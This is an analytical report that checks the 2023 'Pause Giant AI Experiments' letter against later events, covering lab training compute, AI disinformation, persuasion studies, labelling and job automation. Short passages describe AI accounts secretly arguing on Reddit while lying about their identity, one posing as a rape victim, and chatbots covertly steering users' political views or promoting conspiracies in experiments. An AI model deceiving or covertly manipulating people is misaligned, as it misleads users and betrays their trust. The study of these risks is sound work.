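# The 2023 "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter: its claims compared with events through 2025

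## The letter, its signatories, and whether anyone paused

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, eight days earlier. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from new technologies. FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the text when FLI asked them to sign it.

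Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicist John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network. FLI's list of prominent names includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but no executive of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies the request mainly concerned. FLI counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, while *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) puts the total at more than 50,000 in under two months. The text leaked onto social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never signed.

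The letter mixes three kinds of statement. Some are assertions about early 2023: AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the labs were in an "out-of-control race", and nobody was planning for the results with enough care. The companies' own language supports the claim of a race. Struckman and Kupiec recall that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today", and that a Google manager declared a "Code Red". Whether the race was out of control is more a matter of judgement than of fact.

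Four questions follow. One is whether to let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth". Another is "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The other two are whether to build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". The rest of the letter consists of demands, chiefly for the pause itself, shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and new institutions and laws.

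The letter's question about whether we should automate away all the jobs implies that automation on that scale is a real possibility, since there would otherwise be little point in asking. The question itself predicts nothing, but events can bear out or refute the implied warning. A warning is borne out if the harm had appeared by the end of 2025 on something like the scale the wording suggests, partly borne out if it had appeared in a smaller or different form, and not borne out if it had had a fair chance to appear and had not. A warning is not testable if it concerns systems that did not yet exist at that date. AI changed a good deal in 2026, so where later events alter a verdict, the new verdict follows with its date.

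All of these warnings concern what happens if the labs carry on. If the labs had stopped, a couple of years without serious harm would be little evidence of whether FLI was right to worry, so this report must first establish what the labs did.

### What "more powerful than GPT-4" meant

The letter did not define how to measure a system's power. When readers pointed this out, the Future of Life Institute replied that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not specify.

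The quantity in question is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates it at 2.1e25 FLOP, where 1e25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Epoch based the estimate on the hardware OpenAI used and the length of the training run, and labels it low-precision. On FLI's reading, the letter therefore asked labs not to start or continue any training run larger than roughly 2.1e25 FLOP.

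Under the letter's terms, the halt had to last at least six months, or until late September 2023 counting from the letter's date. It also had to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

### What the labs did

Google did not pause. At its developer conference on 10 May 2023, seven weeks after the letter, Google (2023) described its next model, Gemini, as "still in training". Epoch AI estimates that the largest first-generation version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was trained with 5.0e25 FLOP, 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. The estimate is based on known details of Google's hardware and an inference from the model's benchmark scores, so the margin over GPT-4 is uncertain. Google also planned Gemini in several sizes and did not say which of them was in training that day. Still, it was openly building a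 successor to its best models during the proposed six-month pause, and gave no sign of keeping it below GPT-4's level.

Whether OpenAI paused is harder to judge. On 13 April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". The two statements suggest that the leading company in the field went about a year, around twice as long as the letter asked for, without training what it regarded as GPT-4's successor.

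We think it would be a mistake to call this an unnoticed pause, partly because OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. Epoch's estimate of training compute for GPT-4 Turbo is almost the same as for GPT-4. Its estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8e25 FLOP, which would exceed the limit, but Epoch derived that figure entirely from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried the method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4o may have stayed under the limit.

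The letter's conditions are a better guide to whether OpenAI paused than the estimates are. Altman gave no end date, invited no outside check and did not tie OpenAI's plans to anyone else's. He also told the MIT audience that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out. For example, the company had just announced plugins, which let the model take actions on a user's behalf. From outside, a lab between two large training runs looks the same as a lab that is pausing, which is presumably why FLI wanted the halt to be verifiable.

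No government imposed a moratorium. In September 2023, as the six months ended, FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was still complaining that the United States had no AI regulation. Albergotti (2023) told him in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that there had obviously been no pause, and Tegmark did not dispute it.

Training runs then grew well past the limit.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Basis of the estimate |
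|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 1 | Hardware and training time |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2e25 | 1.05 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 2.4 | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | 22 | Hardware, training time and company statements |

Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data above 1e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch also lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 1e25 FLOP. Because that threshold is about half of GPT-4's compute, and the list includes GPT-4 itself, 33 is not a count of violations. Fourteen of the models have estimates higher than GPT-4's. Another eight have no numerical estimate, though several of them, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are likely candidates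 for exceeding GPT-4. Epoch rates only five of the fourteen estimates as high-precision. These cover models from three companies: Doubao-pro from ByteDance, which is Chinese; Llama 3.1-405B and Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training when Epoch made its estimate) from Meta; and Grok-2 and Grok-3 from xAI.

### Why compute was a poor proxy

Counting the models trained with more compute than GPT-4 probably understates how far the labs went beyond GPT-4, because by late 2024 a developer could build a better model with much less compute.

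DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a clear example. A standard approximation for training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter in use, two to make the prediction and four to compute the correction. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report. Multiplying six by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3e24 operations (FLOP), roughly a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

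The formula leaves some things out, including failed experiments and the later stages of training, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of six to change the conclusion. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the best closed models of late 2024, which were clearly stronger than the GPT-4 of March 2023. A cap at GPT-4's training compute, even if perfectly enforced from the day of the letter, would not have prevented DeepSeek-V3 from being trained.

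*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Until then, most training compute had gone into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. From about September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training, the shorter stage that follows. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. It also calculates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

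FLI's proposal was still reasonable for its purpose. At any given time, more compute tends to mean a more capable model, and that relationship would not have changed much in six months. A fixed limit becomes a problem when it stays in place for years, which is also true of compute thresholds in laws.

### What the signatories expected

Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but nobody paused. Most of the available evidence suggests that the early signatories did not expect a pause.

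The best of that evidence is Struckman and Kupiec's survey, which the two MIT students carried out for a course within about two months of the letter. They wrote to 143 people: the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories in person. Almost none had much hope of a six-month halt when they signed, and a large majority did not share the more apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

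They signed more to draw attention to the issue, wanting developers to be more careful, regulators to act and the public to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down somewhat, though he admitted it was impossible to know. The sample is small, and those who replied to the email may well differ from those who ignored it. But the students gathered these answers while the six months were still running, so respondents had less reason to lower their expectations in hindsight.

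Tegmark gave his account later, telling Albergotti in September 2023, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said his main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he credited the letter with bringing on US Senate hearings. This fits what the other signatories told the students. But the president of FLI might be expected to say this after the pause had failed to happen, and the letter itself reads as a literal request for a pause, with a duration and conditions.

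Critics had said from the start that the request could not work. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, collected several of their objections. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that spring to warn about AI, nevertheless thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China instead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem". FLI answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that the labs would welcome a pause if their rivals joined in. Pichai and FLI were describing much the same obstacle, and it remained in 2025, when Epoch AI cited market pressure as a main reason for how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

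Of all the signatories, Musk acted in ways that are hardest to reconcile with signing the letter. In June 2023 he said that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on the record. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) cites a Nevada filing that dates the founding of his own AI company, X.AI Corporation, to 9 March 2023. That was thirteen days before the date on the letter. He launched the company publicly as xAI on 12 July, well within the proposed six-month pause, having already acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for it. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival company Inflection AI, told Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a pause while speeding up his own effort.

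In spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why Musk had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a copy of The Verge's live coverage on techyes.pages.dev. According to that coverage, Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada filing indicates that he incorporated it first. On 30 April, when Musk's lawyer tried to raise the risk of human extinction, the judge said it was "ironic that your client is developing the same technology", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

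Musk may have signed in good faith, willing to stop if everyone else did but seeing no reason to stay out of the race alone. That position is consistent with the letter, which asked for a collective halt. But xAI had barely begun, so it stood to lose less from a six-month freeze at the frontier than OpenAI or Google did, and it went on to train the first model with more than twenty times GPT-4's compute.

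### Partial pauses in 2026

Three years after the letter, two leading companies took steps that resemble parts of what it called for. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for a mechanism for pausing AI development. This proposal concerned how a halt might work, whereas the letter had called for an immediate halt with almost no detail on how to carry it out.

OpenAI did stop training for a time after a security incident in July. It was responding to its own failure, whereas FLI had asked every key actor to stop in advance.

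The closest match came in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was to improve security and work on alignment (making models behave as people intend), and that no incident had prompted it. Publicly delaying a frontier training run so that safety work can catch up is recognisably what FLI had in mind, and the letter would also have allowed the smaller-scale research that Anthropic is continuing. But the minimum delay is less than a quarter of the six months FLI requested, and it applies only to Anthropic.

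## Propaganda and disinformation

The letter warned of a machine-made flood of "propaganda and untruth" but gave no date or measure. Several signatories were more specific that spring. In The Economist in April 2023, Yuval Noah Harari asked readers to imagine how tools that mass-produce political content and fake news would affect the 2024 American presidential race. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, of the Center for Humane Technology, said in a March talk that 2024 would be the last human election because the side with more computing power would win after that. In May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that outsiders would use AI's persuasive lies to affect elections. Steve Wozniak was more worried about fraud and told the BBC that AI would make scams harder to spot.

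Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied to the letter almost immediately in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation (false content, whatever the intent) was one of the main risks of AI, but thought FLI had focused on the wrong kind. They argued that disinformation, which is false content spread to deceive, was already easy to make and that "distributing disinformation is the hard part". They expected the real harm to come from people relying too much on tools that produce plausible sentences rather than true ones. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

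The disagreement is easier to settle if we split the warning into three claims: machines would produce a lot of propaganda and disinformation, it would reach many people, and it would change what they believe.

### Volume

AI now writes about half of new articles on the English-language web, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite, a marketing agency, drew 55,400 articles at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran each through three programs that detect AI writing. The share that was mainly AI-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 48% within two years. It then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

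People often distrust AI detectors, so Graphite tested them first. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, which humans almost certainly wrote. Graphite also had three recent models write articles, and each detector missed fewer than 2% of these on average. Graphite did not test articles that AI drafts and a person then rewrites, so the figure is less reliable for those.

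Half is a large share, but well below some earlier expectations. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 Europol report projected that AI would account for 90% of online content by 2026. Graphite suspects that growth stalled because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results.

None of this measures how much of the text is false. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, comes closer by counting "AI content farms", sites that publish large amounts of AI-written news without disclosing it and look as if people wrote them. It had found 49 by spring 2023, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. In March 2026 it counted 3,006, more than twice as many as a year earlier, with 300 to 500 new sites appearing each month (NewsGuard, 2026).

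Part of that growth reflects better detection. For the first count, analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. NewsGuard now uses detection software and has its analysts check the results. NewsGuard also sells the list to advertisers, which gives it some incentive to report a large number. But the list may well be too short. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone.

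Most of these sites do not seem to be propaganda. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites it has counted, or about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Many of the others invent stories about celebrities and brands to attract clicks and earn advertising revenue. One site falsely claimed that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to drop its sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer.

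We think the claim about volume was correct. Machine-written text flooded the web within about two years of the letter, and thousands of sites publish it as news with little regard for whether it is true. But much more of this text is filler than propaganda.

### Reach

The elections of 2024 gave the claim about reach a fair test, since dozens of countries voted while capable image, voice and text generators were cheap and widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan went through every case in a database of AI use in those elections that the magazine WIRED had compiled, and published the results in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. (A deepfake is AI-made audio, video or imagery that passes for a recording of something real.)

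They judged that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out typed messages. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what it would cost to make something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited the News Literacy Project, an educational non-profit, which found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or misleading captions, were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation about the US election.

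Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own prediction, and a database of known cases leaves out any fake that nobody noticed. AI-written text is especially easy to miss. They acknowledge that the low total might mean entries are missing, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund has only 133 entries and covers a longer period.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the 2024 European elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?*. Most people who saw them already agreed with the message. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around major elections that year. Meta was assessing its own platforms, but it would have had to miss a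 great deal of AI content for the true share to be large.

The best-known case of 2024 shows how easy it was to make a fake. In January, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

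AI saved Kramer perhaps a few hundred dollars on a voice impersonator. He still had to place the calls, and the rules against deceptive robocalls applied whether or not he used AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, although a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025. Nobody has established that the calls kept many people from voting, and Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate.

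Governments and their contractors have had the same difficulty finding an audience. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, published in 2024, described five campaigns, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such content spreads (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the better ones may be harder to catch. Still, the false stories that spread tend to need help from accounts that already have followers. According to NewsGuard, one content farm's claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine reached large American accounts only after Russian state media had repeated it.

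Some AI fakes reached large audiences, which partly supports the letter's claim about reach, but the scale was far smaller than the word "flood" suggests. In 2026, American campaigns overcame the problem of distribution by paying for it. They spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterm elections, according to a count Tadepalli cites. This spending gave AI-made political content a mass audience, though AI-generated advertisements are not necessarily false.

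### Effect on belief

AI's ability to persuade people is now well established, at least in experiments. Science and Nature each published a large study of it in December 2025.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere recruited 76,977 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after talking with one of 19 language models that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

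Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading a fixed message it had written, an advantage of 41%. The conversation moved them roughly 10 points and the message roughly 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) summarises the results: models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The researchers also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, which bears directly on FLI's worry about untruth.

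In the Nature study, researchers randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a chatbot that supported one of their country's leading candidates. In the American trials, conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than a typical video advertisement does, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, according to an article reposted by Brewminate.

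Later experiments found that AI had larger advantages over better opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with championship debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations, and the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. But telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and one leading model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for it.

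In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to hold the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it, which can only happen once it has been received. Experiments mostly measure acceptance. According to Simon, when Chen and colleagues added the cost of reaching people, they estimated that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

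*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) is the most direct test of persuasion beyond a single sitting. In the study, 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and a third group had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

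The most likely explanation is that people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version had few chances to persuade them. If so, the result reflects this lack of opportunity more than AI's skill at arguing. It also covers only one policy, and people who ask a chatbot for voting advice would give it many more chances to persuade them.

Campaigns met the same obstacle in the 2026 midterms when they used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Tadepalli notes that one campaign reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Even if each of those who replied had moved by ten points, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been 0.17 points. Tadepalli also argues that Republicans, who bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, did worse than the polls predicted. We put less weight on this because polls can be wrong for many reasons.

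In one counterexample, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. According to Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them around the 98th percentile of users. They also lied freely about who they were, and one posed as a victim of rape. But the forum's users, unlike most voters, had already agreed to listen.

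The claim that machine-made propaganda would change what large numbers of people believe had not come true by the end of 2025, and evidence from 2026 does not alter that conclusion. Harris and Raskin's prediction about 2024 was wrong. We are less confident about the future, because a lack of attention has limited AI persuasion so far, and people are giving chatbots more attention.

Wozniak's warning about scams has held up better, probably because a fraudster needs to deceive only one person. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. A single case cannot show how common such fraud is, but this one shows that a deepfake can cause a large loss without reaching a mass audience.

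### Whether the critics were right

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about distribution was right for 2024 and 2025. Their observation that nobody had yet made prominent use of language models for disinformation fits those years less well, given the hundreds of Storm-1516 sites.

They were also right that careless reliance on AI would spread errors. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, often poor or missing sourcing, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Although the broadcasters have a stake in the findings because the assistants compete with them for readers, 20% is a high rate of major inaccuracies.

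The critics also predicted that such errors would do more harm than deliberate disinformation, but this cannot be tested on the present evidence. A test would have to measure what people did after reading a wrong answer, and we know of no study that does this on a large scale.

The two risks have also begun to merge. In October 2026, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT was drawing on sites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, it cited these sites in 19 responses, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). All 16 stories published by one of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, were about the same Democratic candidate. Whoever runs the site did not need to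 find readers, because ChatGPT passed its articles on to people who had asked a sincere question. Google's products largely avoided the sites, so companies can reduce this weakness.

### Labels and watermarks

The letter asked for "provenance and watermarking systems to help distinguish real from synthetic". Provenance usually means a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as slight changes to an image's pixels or a model's choice of words.

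China has gone furthest in requiring labels on AI-generated content. Since 1 September 2025, providers there have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public and embed a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for both. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make their generators' output machine-detectable and anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market a few more months to comply with the marking requirement. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Many states regulate political deepfakes, but most of those laws require only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

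Labels have worked poorly. A provenance record disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips the metadata from an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video carrying such a record to eight large platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a note most viewers would not have seen. Watermarks are harder to remove, but rewording a text weakens them, and anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can leave them out. FLI got much of the labeling law it asked for, but so far that law mainly binds companies that were willing to label their output anyway.

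## Job automation

The letter's question about automating away "all the jobs" comes directly after its claim that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". But a model might match people at many tasks and still displace few workers, because it costs too much to run or employers are slow to reorganise.

### What exposure measures

Only one study that the Future of Life Institute cited for its warning of "profound risks" is mainly about jobs. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had human raters and GPT-4 label which tasks in a US government database of occupations were exposed, meaning that a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time they take with no loss of quality. They estimated that 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

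These figures give a task full weight if a chatbot alone would be enough, and half weight if someone would first have to build extra software. The share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed depends heavily on this weighting. By the human raters' labels, it is 3% if only the chatbot counts and up to 49% if the extra software counts in full. The raters knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations. Exposure tended to rise with pay, which gives some support to the letter's phrase "including the fulfilling ones".

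These exposure scores are not a forecast of job losses. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one, and they gave no timeline. Suppose half of a team's hours go on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The team then saves a quarter of its hours. Its employer could do the same work with three-quarters of the staff, or keep everyone and do a third more work. The exposure score is the same in both cases, and whether jobs are lost depends largely on whether customers want the extra work.

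Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

Michael Osborne, a machine-learning professor at Oxford who signed the letter, had already seen people read too much into this kind of estimate. In 2013 he and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey judged 47% of US employment to be at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. By 2025, US payrolls had grown by more than 20 million jobs.

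### Ability: exams and real work

FLI based its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive" on OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which emphasized exam results, and on a Microsoft study of an early version of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in AI Snake Oil that a model's results on tests designed for humans are weak evidence of how useful it is in the real world. A bar exam, for example, is a reasonable test of a law graduate partly because the graduate can also do the many things the exam leaves out, such as interviewing a client, but a language model may not be able to do them.

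Two groups have since tested models on work that professionals actually do, and at the end of 2025 they got very different results.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects range from architectural drawings to animated advertisements. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if its work would be acceptable to a reasonable client and meets the brief at least as well as the professional's.

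In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model released that year, succeeded on 3.75%, or about nine projects. Many failures were basic, such as truncated videos, missing files and a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

Models did much better on OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. Other experts then compared a model's output with a human expert's without being told which was which. In the first results, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a high score, but the top model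 in the first results was a competitor's.

The gap between 3.75% on the Remote Labor Index and 70.9% on GDPval comes mostly from the kinds of work they test. GDPval prompts supply all the context, and the tasks involve no conversation with colleagues and little unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse. The Remote Labor Index asks for a whole finished project, often in video or 3D formats that models handled badly in 2025, though its projects also come with a clear brief. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed both tests and concluded that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

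Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly in 2026. By the middle of the year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result, 15.8%. Part of that rise came from a more generous set-up, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The testers raised the spending limit from $30 to $150 a project for Fable 5 and added a second agent to criticise the first's work. We do not think this makes the result less relevant to jobs, since $150 is still below the median price of a human freelancer. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

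Leading models had scored 79% to 86% on GDPval's public tasks by September 2026, but the same models scored only 58% to 65% on an extended set built by Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and test AI. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones.

Epoch AI has tested models on work closer to a job by giving them its own staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models must find the context for these tasks themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

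Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right about 2023. The best agents of late 2025 still failed at more than 96% of freelance projects, so GPT-4 was not close to competing with freelancers on whole projects, despite its bar exam score. But the letter said AI systems were "becoming" competitive with humans, and it was right about that trend. We score the claim about ability as partly borne out at the end of 2025. By November 2026 it was borne out for well-specified computer work, though still not for whole jobs.

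### Employment: three studies that disagree

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides the strongest evidence that AI has already reduced employment. It uses monthly payroll records for millions of American workers from ADP, a large payroll company. The paper found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed workers of the same age. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

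The 13% figure compares workers within the same firm, so it cannot simply reflect a bad few years at exposed firms. Firms may have cut back on junior programmers in particular, after hiring too many during the pandemic and then facing higher interest rates, and this explanation is harder to rule out. In an August 2026 update, the same economists put the gap at 19%. A gap that keeps growing long after the interest-rate shock is more consistent with AI as a cause, although the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

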